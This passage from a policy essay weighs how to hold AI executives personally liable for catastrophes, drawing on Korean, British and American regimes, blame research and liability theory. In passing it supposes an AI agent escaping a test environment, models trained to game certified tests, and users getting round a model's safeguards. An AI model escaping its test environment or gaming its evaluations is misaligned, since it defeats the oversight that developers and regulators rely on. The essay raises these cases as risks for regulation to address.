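This comparison doesn't isolate the Act's effect either, because small firms may have prepared early and the counts don't adjust for changes in the number of workers or the amount of building work. Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* reports that the government was unwilling to credit the Act with the fall in 2023. Jeong (2026), a Korean lawyer, gives a lower figure for 2022 and considers the decline since then minimal.

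Later figures were mixed. Workplace deaths rose to 457 in the first nine months of 2025, from 443 a year earlier (Korea JoongAng Daily (2025), *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'*). In the first quarter of 2026 there were 113, 24 fewer than a year earlier, although deaths in manufacturing rose by 79% (Kim (2026), *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%*).

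The threat may also have been weaker than the Act suggests. In 2023 the head of a steel company became the first executive to go to prison under it, for one year. But South Korea's National Assembly Research Service found in 2025 that courts had suspended about 86% of prison sentences under the Act. An executive who followed these cases could reasonably expect to stay out of prison even if convicted.

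The sentences in the Aricell case were much harsher. In June 2024, lithium batteries exploded at Aricell's factory in Hwaseong, and the fire killed 23 workers. The following year, a court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, who ran the factory, to 15 years each. These were the heaviest penalties since the Act took effect, according to KBS World's *Aricell Chief Sentenced to 15 Years for Hwaseong Factory Fire* (2025).

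An appeals court cut the terms to four years for Park and seven for his son. It overturned some charges and gave the men credit for compensation settlements with bereaved families. On 20 October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld both sentences and the company's fine of 800 million won (about $600,000), according to The Korea Times' *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (2026).

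Park's lawyers argued that he was chief executive in name only. The courts rejected this, but the appeals judges found too little evidence that he had handed much of the business to his son to escape responsibility, according to The Korea Herald's *Aricell CEO's sentence cut to 4 years in deadly fire case*. His failures were mostly organisational. He hadn't made sure that the company checked for hazards or had a manual for serious accidents, and its risk assessment rules didn't properly cover lithium explosions.

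Other convictions under the Act follow the same pattern. Bizhankook found that the violation courts cited most often, in 24 guilty verdicts, was the lack of a procedure for finding and fixing hazards. An inspector could have discovered that before anyone died, but the Act's criminal penalties apply only after an accident.

### The UK's named senior managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 and was meant to make bankers accountable before anything went wrong.

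A regulator must approve the most senior people before they start their jobs. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing who is in charge of what. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, provided they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify less senior staff in risky jobs every year.

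The most detailed official review is the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. In its survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. These figures reflect opinions rather than measured changes in behaviour, and the PRA warned that firms were answering questions from their own regulator. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that the survey covered less than 10% of regulated firms.

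An independent survey of bank employees is slightly better evidence. The share who believed their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The survey had no comparison group, so something other than the regime could have caused the increase.

Australia copied much of the British approach for its banks. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh surveyed and interviewed executives and their staff at 15 organisations for *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023). They found that senior people felt more accountable and managed risks more diligently. This evidence is also self-reported, and it can't show how many bank failures the rules prevented.

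British regulators have punished few people under the regime. In about 2024, City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported that only two senior managers had received final penalty notices from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. One was Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, whom the FCA banned and fined £1.8 million over misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal later reduced the fine to £1.1 million.

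The FCA was investigating 23 senior managers for possible breaches when it answered a freedom of information request (*FOI11771*). It had opened 12 such investigations in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in 2024. The law firm Ashurst later found seven senior managers, including three chief executives, among 45 new cases against individuals.

One British case closely resembles a rushed model launch. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier that ran the new system. He had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready, and the regulator did not have to prove that he knew the system would fail. The bank paid £48.65 million in fines.

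Defenders of the regime argue that a small number of penalties can be a sign of success, because the regime's main purpose is to prevent problems. People interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) disagreed about whether to read the figures that way. The number of penalties can't settle the argument, because a regime that prevents misconduct and one that ignores it would both produce very few.

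The government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. The first changes took effect in April 2026, and in October the regulators proposed abolishing the yearly certification of less senior staff. Firms could also fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval, though chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need approval. Final rules are due by the end of June 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Under the proposals, a named senior manager would still answer for each part of the business.

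### Signing the accounts under Sarbanes–Oxley

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Each quarter, whether or not anything has gone wrong, a company's chief executive and finance chief must certify that, as far as they know, its financial report contains no important falsehoods. They must also confirm that they have evaluated the company's controls over this information. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if it was wilful.

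Two studies used share prices to estimate the causal effect of certification on investors' confidence. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the leaders of more than 900 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no unusual price movements when the leaders did so. But Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of banks that certified early rose, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts especially hard to check. Neither study measured whether certification made executives more honest.

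Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management* (2008) that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies made less use of accounting adjustments to flatter their profits and more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study compares periods before and after the Act, so it can't isolate the effect of requiring executives to certify their accounts, but it suggests that executives may obey a rule while finding another way to reach the same target. A developer whose chief executive had to certify test scores might similarly train its models to do well on those tests.

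The threat of prison also proved hard to carry out. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges of false certification. He said his subordinates had hidden a $2.7 billion fraud from him. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. Certifying the accounts can stop a chief executive from denying responsibility for them, but prosecutors must still prove she knew they were false.

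### Who do prosecutors reach?

Prosecutors have had very different success with the leaders of companies involved in four well-known scandals:

| Company | What happened | Chief executive | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people | No criminal charge | A jury acquitted the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot |
| Volkswagen | About 11 million cars had software to cheat emissions tests | Charged, but a court halted his trial because of his health | American and German courts gave prison terms to four engineers and managers |
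| Massey Energy | A coal mine explosion killed 29 people | One year in prison | Several subordinates received longer terms |
| Peanut Corporation of America | Contaminated peanut products caused an outbreak linked to nine deaths | 28 years in prison | His brother received 20 years and a quality manager five |

Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived regulators about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. Prosecutors charged one of them, Mark Forkner, with fraud. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation. The charge concerned what Forkner had told regulators, so the jury didn't have to decide whether anyone more senior had been reckless in designing the aircraft or keeping it in service.

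American courts sentenced a Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, faced American charges too but stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. Frontier developers have offices and staff in several countries, so prosecutors could face the same obstacle with some AI executives.

Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy when its Upper Big Branch mine exploded in 2010. He had received frequent reports of safety violations there. He had also recorded many of his own phone calls, and jurors at his trial heard some of them. They convicted him of conspiring to wilfully break mine safety rules, which was only a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of more serious charges about misleading investors. He was fined $250,000, less than 2% of the $17.8 million he had earned in 2009.

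Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, received the longest sentence. His company had shipped products with false certificates of safety, in some cases after tests had found salmonella. When a test result was late, he wrote in an email, "Just ship it." Jurors convicted him mainly of fraud and of selling contaminated food, so prosecutors did not need to prove homicide.

Blankenship and Parnell were closely involved in the decisions that led to their convictions, and both left records that helped prove it. A chief executive is harder to convict when several layers of managers separate her from the decision. Four cases chosen for their notoriety can't establish how often this matters, but a larger set of cases suggests the same pattern.

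Brandon Garrett, an American law professor, examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors deferred or dropped charges against a company. He reported in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) that prosecutors charged an officer or employee in only 104 of these cases, or 34%. They charged 414 people in total, most of them middle managers or below.

In some of the other 66%, the company's failure may have had no individual culprit, as in version C, or the evidence may have been too weak for a jury. Garrett's figures also leave out companies that pleaded guilty or went to trial. Still, an executive who looked at this record before approving a release would have little reason to expect a prosecution.

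### Does delegating a decision shift the blame?

Executives may also be able to avoid blame by having someone else make the decision. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with Swiss students in groups of four. The first player could give everyone five points, or give himself and the second player nine each and the other two one each. He could also delegate the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split.

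One of the two players at risk could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others. The first player lost 4.27 points on average when he made the unfair choice himself, but only 1.31 when he delegated and the second player made it. In that case the second player lost 3.96. Delegating removed about 70% of the first player's punishment, even though he could have guaranteed a fair result.

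The first players seemed to understand this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when someone could. In another version, the same people played ten rounds, and delegation became more common in later rounds. The players doing the punishing didn't learn to blame the delegator more.

Punishment still made fair outcomes more common. The share of groups that ended with a fair split rose from 20% without punishment to 61% with it when people could delegate the decision, and from 35% to 63% when they couldn't. The threat therefore worked about as well when people could delegate, partly because many of those who were handed the decision chose fairly.

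This is fairly good causal evidence, because the researchers set the rules and each student took part in only one version without knowing about the others. But the experiment involved small sums and angry strangers rather than prosecutors. At a company, the person given the decision usually reports to whoever delegated it and may fear losing their job. A chief executive who tells a subordinate to approve a release by Friday keeps much more control than the first player did.

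The law can stop some executives from avoiding liability by delegating. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, officers can still be liable for work they delegated, as the supermarket president John Park was. The British regime holds managers accountable for delegating carelessly. Sarbanes–Oxley has had a more mixed effect, because many chief executives now require their subordinates to sign certificates too. These certificates can bring problems to light, but they also make it easier to blame the subordinates.

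### The costs of personal liability

An executive who fears prison has more to lose if the truth comes out. After the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, Massey's head of security lied to investigators and tried to have documents destroyed. He received three years in prison for this. Personal liability could also discourage managers from commissioning studies, much as companies may avoid analysing risks if juries could penalise them for it.

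Protecting people who report incidents is one way to reduce this problem. America's Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots and others report incidents to NASA, which removes their names. People who report promptly can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. An AI regulator could offer similar protection to staff who report an agent's escape from a test environment. It would need to withhold that protection from an executive who had ordered the test despite a warning.

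Defensive paperwork is the most common complaint about the Korean and British regimes. Soon after the Korean law took effect, The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* described companies that concentrated on protecting their leaders from blame. In Britain, UK Finance's *SMCR* noted criticism that managers focused on recording decisions rather than on the wider culture. UK Finance represents banks, which have an interest in lighter rules, but Hickman and Brener also heard about managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risks.

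Some of this paperwork is useful. Hickman and Brener's interviewees also credited the British regime with clearer records of how firms made decisions. A chief executive who rejects four more weeks of testing may write down her reasons only because she fears an investigation, but her note would still help a board or regulator judge the choice. Paperwork is wasteful when nobody uses it to make or check a decision.

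Excessive caution is harder to measure. In *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2010), Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter compared American companies with British and Canadian ones. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American companies cut research and investment relative to the others and held more cash. This is closer to a causal estimate than a simple before-and-after comparison would be, but the Act changed boards and audits as well as executives' liability, so requiring executives to certify financial reports may have played only a small part.

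Less risk-taking does harm if it delays a useful drug, but it may be what the public wants before a dangerous model is released. The threat of punishment could also discourage the wrong risks. An executive might refuse to release a helpful medical model because any victim would be easy to identify, and still approve an internal experiment whose dangers are much greater but harder to trace.

The British regime has harmed recruitment less than predicted. Hickman and Brener found little effect, although some candidates were reluctant to become non-executive directors. Their interviewees didn't support reports that managers were demanding extra pay for the risk.

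### Could any of this work for rare catastrophes?

Korean employers see hundreds of workplace deaths investigated every year, so they can learn from other companies' convictions. A frontier developer may release dozens of models before one causes a disaster, and its executives may have left by then. If the threat of prison produced no clear improvement in South Korea, even with deaths so frequent, it would be unwise to rely on punishment after a much rarer AI disaster.

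The threat of prison also adds almost no deterrent against the largest catastrophes, because an executive who believes that a model could kill everyone already has her own life at stake. If she goes ahead anyway, she probably thinks that the danger is small or that a rival would otherwise build something worse. The prospect of a trial would change neither belief, and no trial could take place if everyone died.

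Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that rules enforced in advance have an advantage over lawsuits when the people responsible couldn't pay for the harm or might escape being sued. Both conditions apply to an AI catastrophe. His reasoning also favours personal penalties for breaches that a regulator can find before they cause harm. Suppose an executive faces six months in prison for hiding a test result, and inspectors have a 20% chance of catching her. Her average punishment is about 36 days. That is twice the average from a ten-year sentence that she has only a 0.5% chance of serving because it depends on a disaster.

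Good causal evidence shows that inspections can prevent ordinary accidents. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces that the state had chosen at random for safety inspections with similar ones that inspectors hadn't visited. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with no detectable loss of jobs. The penalties fell on employers, so the result supports checking in advance but doesn't show whether punishing executives makes companies safer.

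The British and American regimes also apply before a disaster. A developer could name the person responsible for each safety test, as British banks do, and that person could certify every quarter that the company had finished the tests it promised. The Sarbanes–Oxley research suggests that some developers would do the certified tests and neglect others. Inspectors would have to change the tests over time. AI safety also has no settled equivalent of accounting rules for judging whether a certificate is false.

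The delegation experiment may carry over to AI companies better than the fatality figures, since it concerns how people assign blame rather than how often accidents happen. But people might judge a chief executive much more harshly after 10,000 deaths than students judged each other over a few francs.

To test whether a personal liability law made AI companies safer, researchers would have to measure intermediate results, such as how often developers finish promised tests, how quickly warnings reach senior managers and how many near misses staff report. They could not rely on counting catastrophes, because a decade without one might be luck. The intermediate measures can also be hard to interpret. For example, a rise in reported near misses could mean that developers were becoming more dangerous, or only that their employees were less afraid to report them.

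## Should blame depend on what executives thought or on how the company was run?

When a court decides whether to send an executive to prison, it should look mainly at what she thought. How she ran the company is usually a better basis for lesser penalties, and victims need compensation whatever anyone thought. Many lawyers and philosophers would disagree with at least part of this. Some would blame only people who knew of the danger, while others would blame the company or the person in charge of it. Others would set blame aside and require developers to pay for any harm they cause, or to get a licence before each release.

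### Blame the person who knew

Imprisoning people takes away their freedom and publicly condemns them, which seems unjust if they never chose to do wrong. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave another reason to require a guilty mind. If courts punish only people who choose to break the law, everyone else can plan their lives without fearing prison for an accident.

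Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan take this idea furthest in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They argue that a person is culpable only for choosing to impose a risk that her reasons don't justify, given what she believes at the time. They would abolish punishment for negligence, because someone who doesn't notice a danger hasn't chosen to run it. They also think luck shouldn't affect the sentence. On their view, the chief executive in version A of the invented case would deserve the same punishment in all 100 releases, and the one in version C would deserve none.

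Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a supplements company, wants penalties for AI leaders who release systems despite knowing of serious risks (*Giorgos Tsetis: no one is personally accountable for AI*, 2026). He would also penalise leaders who ignore or underfund their safety teams or hide problems from regulators. He doesn't want to punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He has invested in Anthropic and xAI, so such penalties could cost him money, though he thinks accountability would win customers' trust.

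Tsetis writes that personal legal responsibility made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist. Under American food and drug law, which covers supplements, courts can convict an executive who knew nothing about a violation. A law that punished only executives who knew of a danger would give them less reason to look for one, so his experience supports a stricter rule better than it supports the one he proposes.

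In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) compares AI executives to drunk drivers. He argues that if they push ahead without proper safeguards, they should face possible prison and their companies full liability. Prosecutors can convict a drunk driver who hasn't hurt anyone by proving how much alcohol was in his blood, without proving that he knew he was dangerous. But AI developers have no equivalent of the legal alcohol limit, and Baker's analogy is a good reason to create one.

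### Blame the organisation

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own. Every company has a chart of who holds which position, and rules for deciding when an employee's acts count as the company's. When employees follow these rules, their separate acts become one decision, and the company's reasons for it may differ from those of anyone involved.

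Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Group Agency* (2011) how a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Their argument can be adapted to version C. Suppose a three-person committee will delay a release only if the model gives dangerous help, users can get round its safeguards, and people are already trying to do so:

| Member | Dangerous help? | Weak safeguards? | People trying? | Delay the release? |
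|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote on whether to delay, nobody supports it. If they vote on the findings separately, each of the three gets a majority, and the committee's rule requires a delay. The result depends on the voting procedure as well as the members' beliefs, so it makes sense to ask whether the company chose a good procedure.

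List and Pettit think a group can be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the evidence, and controls what it does. They also warn that if only individuals could be responsible, people could organise themselves so that nobody was to blame for the harm they did together.

Manuel Velasquez objected in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983) that only people form intentions and act on them. He thought that blaming the company lets the guilty hide and makes innocent colleagues suffer. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the prevailing philosophical view that institutions are moral agents, but treats their agency as ultimately reducible to that of the people inside them. If this view is right, an investigator in version C should still look for the managers who designed the release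 process.

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. The philosopher Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. Porter and colleagues think AI makes the problem worse because so many people influence how a system behaves. Thompson worried that if everyone shares the blame, nobody in particular has to answer, and he didn't conclude that only the institution is responsible. In 2014 he proposed making individuals responsible for how they design and oversee organisations.

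Petrin expects AI to make managers' personal fault of marginal importance. Tracing a company's liability to one person's wrongdoing gets harder as AI systems make more decisions that no human foresaw. He thinks it may eventually be unwise to insist that a human make the final decision. Companies would then owe their own duty to use AI safely, and managers would be "stewards" who maintain the systems and controls. He isn't sure managers would still have any personal liability.

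This is a forecast, and courts have not moved far towards it. In a 2026 case about directors' duties that Petrin discusses, an Australian federal court accepted that directors may use AI to help with board papers, but said that "ethical reasoning and judgment rests with directors, not machines".

The forecast also fits some decisions better than others. An AI system that screens job applicants can make thousands of decisions that no manager sees. A frontier developer makes far fewer decisions about releasing models, and at OpenAI the chief executive or his delegate approves each release. As long as a person approves releases, there will be personal choices to judge. A steward who neglects the controls can also be at fault, so AI may change what managers answer for without ending their responsibility.

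### Blame the person in charge

A chief executive can be to blame for not knowing about a danger if it was her job to make sure someone told her. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who gives a patient a treatment without knowing it is harmful, because he hasn't kept up with his medical journals. In version C, the chief executive made her mistake months before the release, when she accepted a process in which nobody had to compare the teams' findings.

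Gideon Rosen's *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) challenges this reasoning by arguing that a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance resulted from an earlier act or omission that they knew was wrong. By this standard, if the chief executive never noticed the gap in her release process, that failure was innocent too. An investigator would have to keep looking further back for a moment when she knowingly neglected her duty, and might never find one.

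A legislature can reduce this problem by putting the duty in writing. If a chief executive signs a statement making her responsible for combining safety findings, she can't say she didn't know it was her job. Porter and colleagues suggest that responsibility is fairly assigned when the task is clear, appropriate to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. The assignment fails the last criterion if a head of safety's bonus depends on launching by Friday. A chief executive has a similar conflict, but she can usually move the launch date.

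An inspector can check whether a reporting system exists without waiting for an accident or knowing what the executive was thinking. It is harder to decide how good the system must be.

### Set blame aside

Someone whose pet tiger bites a neighbour must usually pay for the injury, however careful they were. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would apply the same kind of strict liability to frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects van der Merwe and colleagues' view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

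In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil points out that a claimant who alleges negligence must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, deciding not to build the model doesn't count as one. Suppose the company in version A had done the extra four weeks of work. At $13 million per death, the remaining risk would still cause an average of $650 million of harm:

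0.5% × 10,000 deaths × $13 million = $650 million

A company might expect to earn $400 million from a model that would cause $650 million in harm even if the company took every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, a company that had taken those precautions would owe nothing for the harm, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so it would do better to hold the model back.

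Strict liability would also make companies less afraid to study risks, as a commenter argued on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal on an online forum. If a company must pay compensation whether or not it knew about a danger, it has less to lose by finding out.

The forum proposal goes further than Weil. It would make a company criminally liable for what its AI does, judging the AI's intent as if it were a person's. Another commenter compared the company to the owner of a dog that bites someone. It is reasonable to make the owner pay for the victim's stitches, but not to treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. This is a good reason to use no-fault rules for compensation but to be much more careful about using them for punishment.

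Petrin doubts that strict liability should cover all AI, because the danger depends so much on what a system does. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would apply strict liability only to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would also require guarantees that the most capable systems are safe and controllable before anyone develops or deploys them.

Licensing could also cover the 99 releases in which nobody dies, but it depends on a competent regulator. Baker prefers liability partly because he distrusts the people the Trump administration might choose to oversee AI.

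### The invented case under each approach

| Approach | Version A: she reads the estimate | Version B: she cancels the study | Version C: nobody combines the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the person who knew | The chief executive, if the risk was unjustifiable | The chief executive, for any risk she already knew of | Nobody |
| Blame the organisation | The company, through its chief executive's decision | The company, especially if nobody could challenge the cancellation | The company |
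| Blame the person in charge | The chief executive, for ignoring a warning | The chief executive, for disabling the warning system | The chief executive, if the system was unreasonable |
| Strict liability | The company pays | The company pays | The company pays |
| Licensing | The regulator can delay the release | The regulator can refuse it until the study is complete | The regulator can stop it if someone there compares the findings |

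The approaches differ most in version C. If blame requires a guilty mind, 10,000 people could die through bad management and no one would deserve punishment. Blaming the chief executive instead means punishing a person who didn't know about the danger.

### Can jurors tell knowledge from recklessness?

A rule that depends on an executive's thoughts works only if outsiders can judge those thoughts. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 30 very short stories about a man called John. In one, he leaves planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions that differed only in John's state of mind, and every participant read one version of each story.

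In one experiment, 201 people had legal definitions in front of them and chose the one that matched John's state of mind:

| John's actual state of mind | Participants who identified it correctly |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. In another experiment, 196 people chose punishments on a scale from 0 to 9 without seeing the definitions. Their punishments for knowing and reckless behaviour differed significantly in only six of the 30 situations, and in one of those they punished recklessness more. Other participants saw the definitions, but even those who identified at least 75% of the states of mind correctly did not punish knowing and reckless behaviour significantly differently.

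The stories included John's thoughts, but real jurors have the harder task of inferring an executive's thoughts from emails and testimony. The wording of the charge can matter too. Mott and Solomon, in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, found that mock jurors were less likely to say that someone caused harm "knowingly" when they could choose "recklessly" instead.

The distinction between knowing and reckless conduct may be real even though jurors struggle with it. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, by Jones, Montague and Yaffe, found that knowing and reckless brain states differ, using brain scans and a machine-learning algorithm. But scanning an executive's brain later can't show what state it was in when she approved a release.

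This confusion may not matter much for AI executives, whose cases mostly depend on whether they were reckless or negligent. Participants often misidentified both states of mind, but they punished negligence less than recklessness. In some of the reckless versions, John knew harm was "very likely", so the experiments can't show how jurors would judge someone who knew of a 1% risk.

### Does a bad outcome distort the judgement?

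Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even though the person who made it could not have known the result. In Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), participants judged a surgeon's decision to operate more harshly when the patient died, although the surgeon had the same information either way.

Hindsight can also make a disaster look more predictable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told another group that the city had decided against the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of that group thought the city had been negligent. Warning participants about hindsight didn't remove the effect.

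Shen and colleagues found that punishments rose with the amount of harm. This is weaker evidence of outcome bias, because the stories with more harm described different acts, some of which may have seemed more dangerous from the start.

A disaster can still tell jurors something about the risk. Suppose the safety lead in version A estimated it at 1% and the chief executive honestly believed it was 0.1%. Before the release, an outsider thinks either could be right. If the disaster happens, the chance that the safety lead was right rises to:

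1% ÷ (1% + 0.1%) ≈ 91%

The disaster is good evidence that the chief executive's estimate was too low, but it can't show that she was dishonest or careless when she made it. Jurors could easily confuse the two.

This kind of bias is also a risk for an executive whom a regulator blames for a poor safety system, because almost any system looks inadequate after a disaster. One remedy is for the regulator to assess the system before anything goes wrong and record its conclusions. Strict liability mostly avoids the problem because the court doesn't have to decide whether the company behaved well.

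### Who escapes blame, and who takes too much?

Prosecutors who can settle with a company may never work out which managers were responsible, while those who need an individual to blame may choose whoever is easiest to convict. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish described people who take the blame for automated systems they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. The backup driver in the Tempe self-driving car case pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been distracted, but she had not designed the car or decided to test it on public roads.

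Both failures can happen in the same case, with the company paying a fine and a junior employee going to trial. Porter and colleagues separate causing an event from being morally to blame for it. They count a person as a cause if that person's action was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the event. In version C, the engineer who uploaded the model, the chief executive and the criminal who misused the model could all meet that test. The engineer would not be to blame if she followed normal procedures and had no warning. An investigator should therefore ask what each person knew and whether they had the power to change the release or the process behind it.

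A company can be at fault for letting one person overrule its safety team, and that person can still be fully to blame for doing it. Neither French nor List and Pettit treat blame as a fixed amount to divide between the company and its staff.

### Who pays after a catastrophe?

Like a large fine, strict liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. The disaster in the invented case would cause $130 billion of harm. If the company were worth $30 billion and had a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster, it would expect to pay:

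0.5% × $30 billion = $150 million

It would therefore still release a model that earned $400 million. The victims would bear the other $100 billion, an average of $500 million per release.

Weil would recover that missing $500 million through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose the same flaw has a 5% chance of causing a minor incident before any disaster. An extra $10 billion in damages for that incident would close the gap:

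5% × $10 billion = $500 million

If the chance of a minor incident were only 1%, the extra damages would have to be $50 billion, more than the company could pay. In a reply to a reader, Weil accepted that his approach wouldn't work very well if decision-makers expected these minor incidents to be rare. A company might also prevent minor incidents without making the large one less likely. To discourage this, he would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the best further precautions against the minor harm would also have reduced the larger danger.

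American courts would have to change the law to adopt Weil's approach, because they award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on disasters that didn't happen. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that the approach may violate the constitutional right to due process and would give companies too little guidance about which precautions to take. The paper suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums that reflect their risks.

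*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules modeled on those for nuclear power. For the most serious AI accidents, the developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a fixed limit. The paper argues that a limit weakens deterrence less than it might seem, because a company can never pay more than it has. The limit also makes the risk easier to insure, but victims would still need someone else to cover losses above it.

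No payment could make up for the largest disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that commercial insurers can't cover existential risks. After a catastrophe that bankrupted an AI company but left the courts working, prosecutors could still charge its executives. Only rules that apply in advance, such as licensing, would help with anything worse.

### Combining the approaches

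A legislature could use different tests for different consequences. The company would compensate victims even if they couldn't prove it was at fault. Its chief executive would have a personal duty to maintain a system that finds dangers and reports them to her, and a regulator could fine her or ban her from the industry for neglecting that duty. Courts would reserve prison for executives who consciously disregarded a serious risk or lied about it. If lawmakers also wanted to condemn the company, they could add a failure-to-prevent offence.

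The company would then pay in all three versions of the invented case. In version A, the chief executive could go to prison if the risk was clearly unjustifiable. In version B, the regulator could ban her for cancelling a required study and would not have to prove what she suspected. In version C, she could face a fine or a ban, but not prison, if her release process was unreasonable.

The personal duty would also make it riskier to stay ignorant. Suppose cancelling the study spares her a 0.5% chance of ten years in prison, or 18 days on average. If cancelling it also carried a 20% chance that inspectors would find out and ban her for two years, she would lose almost five months of work on average.

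Under this combination, a good reporting system creates evidence that could later send the chief executive to prison, so she may prefer one that satisfies the inspector but finds very little. The regulator would have to test whether warnings reach her, for example by taking a sample that engineers raised and tracing how far each one got. Lawmakers would also have to stop the company from reimbursing her fines. A licence shouldn't excuse the company from paying compensation, or the company would have little reason to do more than the licence required.

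Staff who fear prison may also be unwilling to explain an accident. In aviation, American law bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Lawmakers could create a separate investigator for AI accidents whose reports have the same protection. This would not remove the fear completely, because prosecutors could still gather the facts on their own.

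Little good evidence shows that personal penalties prevent serious accidents, so the case for prison in version A rests mainly on what the chief executive deserves. Alexander and Ferzan would probably still object to fining her in version C, where she did not knowingly take a risk. A ban is easier to defend, because a regulator can remove someone for running a dangerous process badly without declaring her a criminal.
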